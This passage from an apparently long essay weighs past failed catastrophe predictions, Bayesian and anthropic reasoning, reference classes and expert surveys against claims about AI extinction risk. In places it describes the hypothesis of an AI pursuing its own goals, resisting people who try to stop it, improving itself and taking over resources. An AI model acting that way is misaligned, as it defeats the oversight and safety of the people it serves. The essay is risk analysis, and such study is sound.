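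Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings that came on their own were true more often than those that came amid other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference. These tendencies have exceptions, the biggest being Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer outside any research institution.

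Lawless chose his cases before their outcomes were known, so Mazur's 58% is more reliable than any figure drawn from a list of failures. But every case had become a public controversy, so the sample omits warnings that officials quietly accepted or that no journalist noticed. The warnings also concerned health hazards, such as a herbicide on cranberries, which scientists might be better at judging than the future of civilisation.

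Conservation researchers have similarly reviewed their own predictions. In 2009 William Sutherland and colleagues listed 15 little-known issues that might become important for wildlife, and they revisited the list in *Ten Years On*. Five issues appeared to have had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Most importantly, the list predates the outcomes. But the researchers assessed their own list, and they judged partly by how much attention each issue had received in journals and the news. Some of the issues, such as synthetic meat, weren't warnings of harm. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* overstates the result by calling the five "major global issues".

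David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected warnings much closer in severity to those about AI. Their 2021 paper, *Apocalypse now*, lists 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse, starting with the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed, and all 48 were wrong. The 11 predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away.

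The 100% failure rate is less informative than it seems, because anyone still around to count in 2020 was bound to find it. The number of predictions and their wording are more informative, but they depend on how the search was done. The university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), gives no rule for which predictions were included. Rode and Fischbeck kept 31 predictions that were still open, which is a good sign, because someone collecting failures would normally discard them. However, their set has about nine times as many predictions a year from 2000 onwards as before. Climate became a much bigger subject, but newer predictions are also easier to find online.

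The expired predictions also lean towards short deadlines. Only 11 predictions were made before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired ones were made in 2000 or later, with deadlines of no more than about twenty years. Predictions from that period with fifty-year deadlines have not yet expired.

The 48 predictions also amount to fewer than 48 separate tests. Ehrlich and Prince Charles each contributed several, and campaigners who take a deadline from the same report have made one prediction between them. A checker using the coding sheet would count each speaker once per hazard, group speakers who relied on the same research, and set aside deadlines for action. That would leave fewer than 48, but still enough to embarrass people who predict apocalypse by a given year.

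Rode and Fischbeck's most useful finding concerns who sounds certain. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that mentioned none had more search results. A compiler who simply searches the web will tend to find confident non-scientists, without meaning to be unfair to anyone. (Some of those search results may have come later, from pages mocking the failure, in which case the lists themselves are part of the effect.)

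### Reassurances that proved wrong

Lists of failed predictions seldom include experts who wrongly told the public not to worry. For example, in 1990 a cat in Britain developed a brain disease like BSE, the "mad cow" disease then spreading through cattle. This suggested that BSE might cross to other species, and perhaps to people. Sir Donald Acheson, the government's chief medical officer, told the public that beef was safe. The official inquiry, quoted in The Telegraph (2000), criticized him for not explaining that he considered beef safe only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts of the cow that might be infective. People who compile failed predictions often leave out conditions in the same way. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) adds that officials kept reassuring people about beef and did not tell them of any change in the likelihood that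 humans could catch the disease. In 1996 the government announced that humans probably had caught it, and 178 people in Britain have since died.

The second case is from finance. On 17 May 2007 Ben Bernanke, the head of the US Federal Reserve, told bankers in Chicago that he expected trouble in subprime mortgages (home loans to risky borrowers) to have only a limited effect. According to Builder's *Bernanke*, he did "not expect significant spillovers" to the rest of the economy. Three weeks later, in *The Housing Market and Subprime Lending*, Bernanke (2007) said there had been no major spillovers thus far. A recession began that December, the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed the following September, and American unemployment reached 10% in 2009. Bernanke had hedged his forecast with "we believe" and "likely", and the coding sheet should record that, as it would for someone who predicted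 disaster.

Japanese officials gave a more concrete reassurance when they designated tsunami shelters. In 2011 the sea reached some of those shelters and killed people inside. Bayesian Investor complains that Clarke and Eddy spend many pages on the Fukushima reactors and two sentences on the shelters, although many people had apparently warned that Japan's precautions overlooked evidence from a tsunami in 869.

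These three cases are hand-picked failures, so they can't give a failure rate, and neither can a list of failed predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could measure one because he collected predictions from 284 experts in fields such as politics and economics, then waited for the outcomes. A review reproduced in Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting* gives the results for 82,361 of those predictions. About 15% of the events that the experts thought had little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain didn't. The experts were overconfident in both directions, so quoting only one of these figures would be misleading.

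The questions mostly concerned the next one to five years of ordinary politics, so the 15% doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe that experts dismiss. Reviewers also often exaggerated how badly the experts had performed, according to Tetlock and his co-authors in *Long range subjective probability*, which scores forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that nobody could fully check until 2022.

### Extinction leaves nobody to keep the list

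Rode remarks that truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure". Imagine a thousand planets, each with a 10% chance of losing its whole population this century. Everyone dies on about a hundred of them. On the other nine hundred, historians find that every warning of extinction was wrong. Historians on a thousand safe planets would find the same. So we can't work out which kind of planet we live on from the fact that nobody has ever correctly predicted human extinction.

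Survival seems to be at least some evidence of safety, though some people conclude that it is none, and philosophers still argue over how to treat evidence that only survivors can have. A patient who is given six months to live and is alive ten years later has good reason to doubt his doctor, even though he could never have observed the opposite result. Likewise, survival since 1970 counts heavily against anyone who was certain that humanity would be gone by 1990, but, as with Hubinger's forecast, only slightly against someone who gave extinction a 10% chance.

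Collecting more failed prophets doesn't strengthen the evidence about the danger itself, since their predictions are all tested against the same fact, the planet's survival. It does add support to the weak claim that confident prophets deserve caution.

Survivorship therefore means that people who warn of extinction can't be expected to produce an earlier extinction warning that came true. Clarke calls the habit of dismissing a danger because it has never happened "first occurrence syndrome", MIT News reports. People could raise that objection to extinction warnings until the day extinction happened. But survivorship doesn't excuse a forecaster who gave a date, claimed near certainty and was wrong, or one who moved the deadline without admitting it. It also isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

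The excuse also applies only to extinction or near-extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people, and some of them would look up who had warned of it. Researchers can score warnings of disasters that size in the normal way, and a fair sample should include them.

### A sampling rule

A reader who wants a better collection of warnings has to make five choices and write them down before looking up any outcome. The numbers below are one reasonable set.

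1. *Source.* Choose publications that recorded warnings at the time, and read all of them or a random part. For experts' warnings, the reports of national academies and UN agencies would do, together with the journals Science and Nature. Search for "catastrophe" or "threat to civilisation", and avoid "scare", "hoax" and "false alarm", which bring up cases that somebody has already judged.
2. *Period.* Take warnings published between 1945 and 1995, whatever date they gave for the harm. Most of the dated ones will have expired. Report those that are still open, or that have no date, separately.
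3. *Severity.* Include a warning only if the person giving it foresaw at least ten million deaths or the collapse of organised society in several countries. Judge this from the original wording. Keep warnings of outright extinction in a group of their own, since that group can't contain a success.
4. *Experts.* Count people as experts if they had already published research on the hazard when they gave the warning, and count an official panel once, however many members it had. Everybody else goes in a second column. That is where Ehrlich's famine forecasts belong.
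5. *Stopping.* Settle the number in advance, for instance the first hundred warnings in random order, and carry on to that number even if the answer looks obvious after thirty.

Two people should then fill in the coding sheet separately, and at least one of them should answer the questions about severity, date and condition without knowing what happened. They should also publish the warnings they left out and explain why, so that a critic can put them back and recount. The recounts of the global cooling papers would have been much easier to judge if everyone had done this.

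The rule would bring in cases that rarely appear on anybody's list. If an epidemiologist warned in the 1980s that AIDS would kill more than ten million people, the sample would include that warning as a success, since the disease has killed over 40 million. It would include Rasool and Schneider's paper in Science on haze and ice ages as a conditional prediction. Monbiot's famine column would drop out because he wrote it for a newspaper in 2002. Several of the best-documented cases, including acid rain in lakes, saccharin and the year 2000 billing errors, would also drop out because they fail the severity test. A sample that suits the comparison with AI will therefore be smaller than the full record of warnings.

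Every source has some bias. Editors reject some warnings and governments keep others secret, and nobody knows how those would have scored. Mazur found little connection between how much news coverage a warning got and whether it was true. If that holds more widely, a sample of published warnings shouldn't be badly skewed. But he tested 31 cases, all about health, so a collector should check the finding again with the new sample, perhaps by comparing front-page warnings with those that stayed in the journals.

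## Turning the record into a probability

A fair sample of past warnings would yield a failure rate. To turn that rate into a probability for AI, someone also has to decide which past cases are comparable to AI, and careful counting cannot settle that.

One event belongs to many classes, and the classes have different base rates. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated it with an invented patient, John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, so Smith's chance of benefiting is 10% or 90% depending on which group his doctor looks up. He also belongs to many other groups, such as men of fifty.

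Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, advised forecasters to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if such statistics existed. The advice fails for AI because the narrowest class, machines that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, has no members yet, and every wider class leaves out something that might matter.

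Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who define probability as a frequency, and that people who define it as a degree of belief or a physical tendency have it too unless their theory gives no guidance on which number to adopt. On his view every probability is relative to some condition, so a forecaster should say what the condition is. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) describes statistical tools that can reduce the problem across many predictions made at once, such as a hospital's risk estimates for all its patients. These tools can't find the right number for one patient, and the first superhuman AI would also be a single case.

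### Counting failures

If every warning in a sample of past catastrophe warnings failed, the base rate is zero. That doesn't show that a new warning, such as the one about AI, has no chance of being right, just as three tails in a row don't show that a coin has no heads.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple estimate for such cases. Call the unknown share of warnings that come true p, and begin by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the share is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long run of failures makes the high values of p hard to believe. Averaging p with these weights gives the chance that the next warning comes true:

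∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

For the 48 expired predictions of climate apocalypse that Rode and Fischbeck collected, the rule gives 1/50, or 2%. But it assumes the 48 are independent, which they aren't. If they amount to only three independent cases, the rule gives 1/5, or 20%, and with ten it gives about 8%. Nobody has worked out how many independent cases there are.

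The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Laplace's rule gives a catastrophe warning a 50% chance before anyone has seen a single case, which is generous. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more of the initial weight near 0 and 1 and gives a probability of 1/(2n + 2) after n failed warnings, or about 1% for 48 cases and 12.5% for three. Switching to it roughly halves the estimate, a much smaller effect than the roughly tenfold change from counting the cases differently.

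The 2% is the chance that the next prediction of the same kind, a dated climate apocalypse, comes true by its date. It is the chance that AI kills everyone only if AI warnings belong in that class, which is the point in dispute. It isn't a risk per year or per century, since predictions with deadlines of five years and fifty years count equally. It also leaves out real dangers that arrive after the forecaster's deadline. Accepting the 2% as it stands does not show that governments can ignore AI risk, because no airline would fly a plane that had a 2% chance of crashing.

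### A warning as a test result

Most people already have some idea of how dangerous a new thing is before anyone warns them about it. For them the useful question is how much the warning should change their minds. A doctor asks the same question about a positive test, and the answer comes from Bayes' rule:

P(catastrophe | warning) = P(warning | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(warning),

where P(warning) counts warnings about harmless things as well as dangerous ones.

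Suppose that of 10,000 new technologies and other possible hazards, 100 lead to catastrophe and 9,900 are harmless. Experts warn in advance about 80 of the 100. The chance that a warning is right then depends on how many of the harmless ones they also warn about.

| Share of harmless things that experts warn about | True warnings | False warnings | Chance that a warning is true | Share of warnings that fail |
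|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 40% | 80 | 3,960 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| 80% | 80 | 7,920 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 95% | 80 | 9,405 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, more than nine in ten warnings are false. Someone in that scenario could accurately list 990 failed predictions. But a warning would still raise the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 7.5%, so ignoring warnings because of that list would be a serious mistake.

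At 80%, experts warn about harmless things as often as they warn about dangerous ones. A warning is then no evidence either way, and the probability stays at 1%, the same as before the warning. So a record of false alarms can at most cancel the warning's effect on the probability.

The bottom row is the one exception. If warnings are *rarer* before real catastrophes than before harmless developments, then hearing one is mildly reassuring. This could happen if the worst dangers came from secret weapons programmes while critics focused on open research. It could also happen if people usually acted on warnings and fixed the hazards, but then the safety would come from heeding warnings, so it wouldn't justify ignoring the next one. A doubter who takes warnings about AI as a sign that it is less dangerous would need evidence of some such pattern. Lists of failed predictions can't provide that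 evidence, because they leave out the disasters that nobody foresaw.

Only the ratio between the two rates matters. If experts warned about 20% of catastrophes and 10% of harmless things, each warning would double the odds of catastrophe, as it does with rates of 80% and 40%.

To find out which row is most accurate, a researcher would need to count the harmless things that nobody warned about, such as zips, refrigerators and ballpoint pens. Trains and electricity are stock examples of technology panics, yet nobody seems to have found a scientist who expected either to end the world. Expert warnings of global catastrophe are therefore probably much rarer than harmless inventions. That would favour the upper rows for such warnings, and the lower rows for complaints that something new is bad for children.

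The 1% starting probability in the example was arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, someone who started at 10% would end at 47%, and someone who started at 0.01% would end at about 0.08%. They can use Bayes' rule to update on a warning, but they again need a reference class to choose where to start.

### What survivors can learn

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a blog post shared on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to Ryan Briggs's point that predictions of the world's end have always failed. The post argues that we notice doomsday preachers only when they are wrong, so "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job".

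The post relies on an idea from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. Their example is a giant volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Take 100 planets like Earth. On 50 of them the volcano stays quiet. On the other 50 it erupts, and people survive on five. That leaves 55 planets with geologists, of whom those on five find an eruption in their past, or one in eleven. The true rate is one in two, 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the true rate exceeds what survivors find by a factor of

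(1 − P + PQ)/Q.

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should have any confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events certain to wipe out humanity. They call the part of history that leaves no witnesses the *anthropic shadow*. They cite a chart of the Earth's impact craters as a possible sign of it. The chart has no very large, recent craters, and it couldn't have any if such impacts left nobody to study them.

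Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) had already made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, prompted by fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State might destroy the planet. They reasoned that even if something sterilised the average region of space every thousand years, the remaining observers would find a long, lucky history behind them. The possible causes they list include a hostile race of robots colonising space. Since survival alone couldn't give them a limit on how often such catastrophes happen, they tried to derive one from the times at which habitable planets form.

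Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic in the volcano example but says that it answers the wrong question. The example starts from a known risk of one in two and predicts what survivors will find, whereas real survivors must estimate the risk from what they have found. They have two pieces of evidence. Humanity has lasted through many generations, which suggests that deadly eruptions are rare and lowers the estimate. They can also count the eruptions in the rocks. Given that everyone survived, even one eruption in eleven periods suggests that eruptions are common, which raises the estimate. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out, so if the record is long enough, survivors should believe a rate close to the one they observe.

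Thomas supports this with an example in which Jacob flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays quiet. Its silence makes it more likely that there were few heads, but once Jacob has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. In the volcano story, eruptions correspond to heads and extinction to barking. Unlike extinction, though, a bark wouldn't have killed the observer, so Thomas adds Jill, who lives safely on Mars and reads the same geological records as Jack on Earth. Only Jill could have found the Earth dead, but Thomas argues that she and Jack should draw the same conclusion because they have the same evidence.

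Readers of the forum post had a version of the same argument. A commenter called Toby replaced the volcano with a biased coin, and extinction with a blue tile being painted red, which might happen after a head. People who see a blue tile have on average flipped fewer heads than the coin's bias predicts, but the correct estimate for each of them is still the share of heads they counted. The blogger replied that a person with a red tile is alive to see it. Toby granted the difference but couldn't see why it should change the answer, and the exchange ended there. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a separate forum post, also argues for leaving the effect out of risk estimates, though it calls its conclusion extremely uncertain.

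The weakest point in Thomas's argument, which he raises himself, is that the number of people who ever live depends on whether a disaster strikes. If someone didn't yet know which person in history he was, learning that he is Jack would be evidence for histories with fewer people, because he had a better chance of being Jack in those. This reasoning leads to the "doomsday argument", which holds that extinction is likelier than it looks. Thomas replies that ordinary estimates of chance shouldn't depend on such a bizarre starting point. Philosophers who disagree can keep some version of the shadow, but they need an unusual rule about which people to count themselves among.

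Thomas has the better argument on the main question. Survival is evidence of safety, but the evidence builds up slowly. In the earlier example, a thousand dangerous planets each have a 10% chance of extinction in a century, and another thousand are safe. After one century, a survivor who knows nothing else has a 47% chance of living on a dangerous planet. If the danger continues, about 349 dangerous planets still have people after ten centuries, and the chance falls to 26%.

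Humanity's long survival gives doubters of AI risk less support than they might hope. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed to put an upper limit on the natural risk of extinction. By Thomas's account, they found that this history supports a risk of one in 100 million a year about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. That limit applies to asteroids, volcanoes and other dangers that were present throughout that time. Superhuman AI did not exist in any of those years, so surviving them is almost no evidence about how dangerous it would be.

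Catastrophes short of extinction are better data because both sides of the dispute agree about them. If humanity is nearly certain to survive a catastrophe, Q is nearly 1 and the correction almost disappears. With a 50% chance of disaster and a 99% chance that humanity survives it, the correction factor is 1.005.

A base rate for large disasters isn't a base rate for extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses this distinction, since the death of billions or the collapse of civilisation would still leave *Homo sapiens* in existence. A forecaster therefore needs a second number, the share of catastrophes that end in extinction. If the record of large disasters suggested a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, and one such catastrophe in ten ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 0.5%. History can help estimate the 5% but hardly helps with the one in ten, which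 depends on whether an AI would be trying to kill the survivors.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff is one of the few people to have tried the whole exercise for AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which he calls rough and non-academic, he gathered dozens of base rates for what might follow the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outperforms people at all kinds of tasks. His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the reference classes. The table gives his figures for extinction within fifty years.

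| Reference class | What he counted | Lowest to highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that it wiped out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Extinctions, of which there were none, with a Jeffreys prior | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects in cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
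| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, germ warfare, exploding stars and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |

The averages for the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than a thousand, partly because the rows measure different things. A car with faulty brakes counts as a "catastrophe" in the third row, while the last row counts only events that kill everyone on Earth. Freitas-Groff also thinks that killing every human by accident is very hard, and that something pursuing a goal could do it more easily. Asteroids and exploding stars have no goals, so he expects the last row's estimates to be too low for AI. He admits that they could instead be too high, because scientists have checked those threats much more thoroughly than the threat from AI.

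The species row shows the reference class problem most clearly. About half of all species of very large animals died out in the tens of thousands of years after humans reached them, which taken directly gives a probability of 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have driven nothing to extinction. Dividing by eight gives about 6%, and dividing instead by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%. All three figures are based on the same extinctions. He also included mammals that people brought to islands, where each new predator raised a native bird species' risk of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and plant-eaters didn't raise it at all.

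He then had to decide how to compare fifty years of a superhuman AI with the history of biological species. If the AI acted at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in that time. If the amount of computation matters instead, those fifty years could be equivalent to all of human history. He guessed that the two assumptions deserved about equal weight.

Biological evidence can also point in other directions. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses the biological record of general intelligence to reason about the likely course of AGI, but it asks whether intelligence helps its possessors survive. It compares the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* with species that have lasted much longer, and acknowledges that this comparison has survivorship bias, because the species alive today are the ones that haven't died out yet.

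The row for inventions is closest to what doubters have in mind when they cite trains and electricity, though Freitas-Groff himself decided which inventions could have seemed threatening. No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate is simply 1/(2n + 2), where n is the number of inventions counted. Grouping them into nine broad categories gives 5%, while counting all 81 separately gives 0.6%. The same choice arose earlier between counting three failed predictions and counting 48. He regards the row as more of an upper limit because it uses no other information, such as how long humanity has already survived.

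He gave the most weight to the species class and then to the known extinction threats. He thinks today's AI systems provide little evidence about extinction, because too few incidents have killed anyone. His overall estimate is about 4% with an ordinary average and about 0.03% with a geometric average, which multiplies the figures instead of adding them and so gives the low ones more influence. These results differ by more than a hundredfold, so the exercise settles little. It still gives some support to moderate views, because the top of his range is far below Yudkowsky's near certainty and the bottom is well above zero.

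His figures also assume that superhuman AI is invented. The fifty years in his method start when it arrives, so anyone who thinks it might not arrive by 2070 would need to multiply the figures by the chance that it does. Besides extinction, he estimated what share of humanity's resources such an AI would come to control, using classes such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments spend. His range was 5 to 60%, with averages between 16 and 26%. Losing control of a quarter of the world's resources would not by itself kill anyone, but he thinks the risk of some kind of permanent disaster, including extinction, lies between his extinction figures and his resource figures.

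### The charge that AI escapes every class

Doubters complain that people who fear AI dismiss such numbers by rejecting every comparison. They answer failed predictions of famine by saying that AI isn't like famine. They say earlier inventions don't count because none of them could think, and today's AI systems don't count because future ones will be cleverer. They dismiss any obstacle in the story by imagining a machine clever enough to overcome it. Doubters object that no evidence can count against such an argument, and that many failed prophets also explained that their own case was different.

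This is a fair objection to anyone who says only that AI is unprecedented. If AI belonged to no reference class, we would have no more reason to put the chance of doom at 95% than at 0.01%.

But there can be good reasons to set aside a class. John Smith's doctor may ignore the statistics for English people in general because tuberculosis changes what the air of Madeira does to him. Smith's surname also sets him apart from most English people, but it gives the doctor no reason to ignore those statistics. So anyone who wants to take AI out of a class has to name a feature that the other members lack and explain why it changes the risk. People usually argue that an AI could pursue goals of its own, resist people who try to stop it, and design better versions of itself. Coffee, trains and electricity did none of these things. Researchers can also look for early signs of these abilities in current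 systems, so evidence can bear on the claim, provided that the people who make it say in advance what would lower their estimate.

Some doubters also make an exception for their own view when they argue that the base rate of human extinction is zero and that forecasts should start there. Under Bayes' rule, a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever happens, so no evidence could change their belief, which is what they object to in others. The zero also depends on choosing humanity as the reference class. Among all species that have ever lived, extinction is the normal outcome. *AI Risk and Survivorship Bias* similarly objects that Andreessen and LeCun compare AI with a skewed sample of technologies, the ones that turned out to be safe.

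Forecasters call this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis", and some conclude that the whole method is useless. Freitas-Groff argues that it is useful because some classes are more plausible than others, and laying them out shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. In his analysis, the more weight someone gives to what humans did to other animals, the more worried they should be. Yudkowsky has complained that people use the "outside view", meaning a forecast from similar past cases, to shut down discussion. Freitas-Groff responds by starting with base rates and then asking how far each specific argument about AI should shift the odds.

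The starting probability determines how strong the specific arguments need to be. Someone who starts at 4% and ends at 10% is claiming that what they know about AI is about 2.7 times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. A few good experiments might justify that modest claim. Starting at 0.03% and ending at 10% would require a factor of about 370.

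## What experts say about AI risk, recorded in the same way

Most people who quote a percentage for AI risk took it from a survey or from one researcher's personal estimate, and few worked it out from base rates. Those figures should be recorded in the same way as Lodge's prediction of an ice age and Ehrlich's prediction of famine. The coding sheet needs one more field for AI, the speaker's interest, because many of the people giving warnings work for the companies that build the technology.

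### Panels and surveys

The newest expert figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, company staff, policy researchers and economists whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two conditions.

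| Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or beat the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who gave the two scenarios equal chances would put the risk at about 6% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects a 15% chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause, and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

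Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. Some of the optimists expected smaller disasters to push governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. They were predicting that action would avert the catastrophe, as it did with ozone, so their low risk estimates don't support ignoring the warning.

LEAP is a chosen panel, so it has no response rate in the usual sense. The best-known survey of the field is older. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15%. One question asked how likely it was that progress in AI would some day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk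 from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts asked different respondents two other versions of the question. One covered only the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%. The other covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. Losing control is just one way the broader event could happen, so it can't sensibly be rated as more likely than the broader event, and the 5% is therefore a rough figure.

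AI Impacts tried to keep worried researchers from replying more often than others. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it also means that many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question. The sampling rule counts as experts only people who have published research on the hazard itself, so most of the 2,778 respondents would go in the second column.

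Critics also object to the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says that almost any result could be used to support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, complains that it never specified how extinction would happen. The answer format matters too. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated the experiment, and that a person who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the 5% is accurate.

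AI Impacts concedes that researchers commonly express more concern about other harms than about extinction. A 2025 survey led by Cian O'Donovan at University College London had a response rate of only 4%. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) takes its headline figure from that survey's open question about people's worries, though a checker should read the survey before citing the figure. When the Council on Foreign Relations polled 350 experts in 2026, their top concerns included lost jobs, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators. These findings don't contradict the 5%, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation.

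The choice of respondents affects the results more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Their median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among people. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasters, so citing the models' answers as separate evidence probably counts the human surveys twice.

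### Superforecasters and AI specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022 on the risks humanity faces this century. The tournament brought together specialists in each risk and superforecasters, whose record was in predicting ordinary events over short periods. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at about 2%, while the median AI specialist put it at 12%. For extinction, the figures were 0.38% and 3%.

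Each group had a possible bias. About 42% of the specialists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about a year, few of which involved anything unprecedented.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, to find out why they disagreed. It reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Ignorance on either side is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 150 times, because the two groups had heard each other's arguments.

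The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. This evidence therefore gives no reason to trust one group more than the other. Both underestimated AI progress, so both may have expected the technology to arrive later than it will. The institute can't yet say which group was right about the danger.

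### Statements by people in the field

Individual statements get more attention than surveys. The table lists six from 2025 and 2026, with the details that someone compiling them later would be most likely to leave out.

| Speaker and date | What would happen | Probability | Due | Condition | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Above 10% | 2036 | None stated | Leads alignment research at Anthropic |
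| Marcus Williams, September 2026 | Human extinction | 70% | 2029 | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | Works at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies | About 50% | No date | Refers to AI smarter than people | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Buck Shlegeris, November 2026 | Normal life ends for "you" | Maybe 20% | November 2027 | None stated | Runs a research group on AI safety |
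| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | AI takes over | "High" | November 2029 | None in the sentence | Member of OpenAI's nonprofit board |
| Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, 2025 | Human extinction | The "expected outcome" | No date | Someone builds superhuman AI with roughly today's methods | Campaigns for a halt |

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's sentence from his reply to Coxon's resignation. Fortune (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superhuman AI. The figures for Williams and Irving appear together in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which takes Williams's from a news report. Irving repeated his number in his essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). The last row comes from *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues,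 2025), which also quotes Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, a risk of "more than 50%" with no time frame. The two estimates could be consistent, but a compiler could make him sound moderate or extreme by citing only one.

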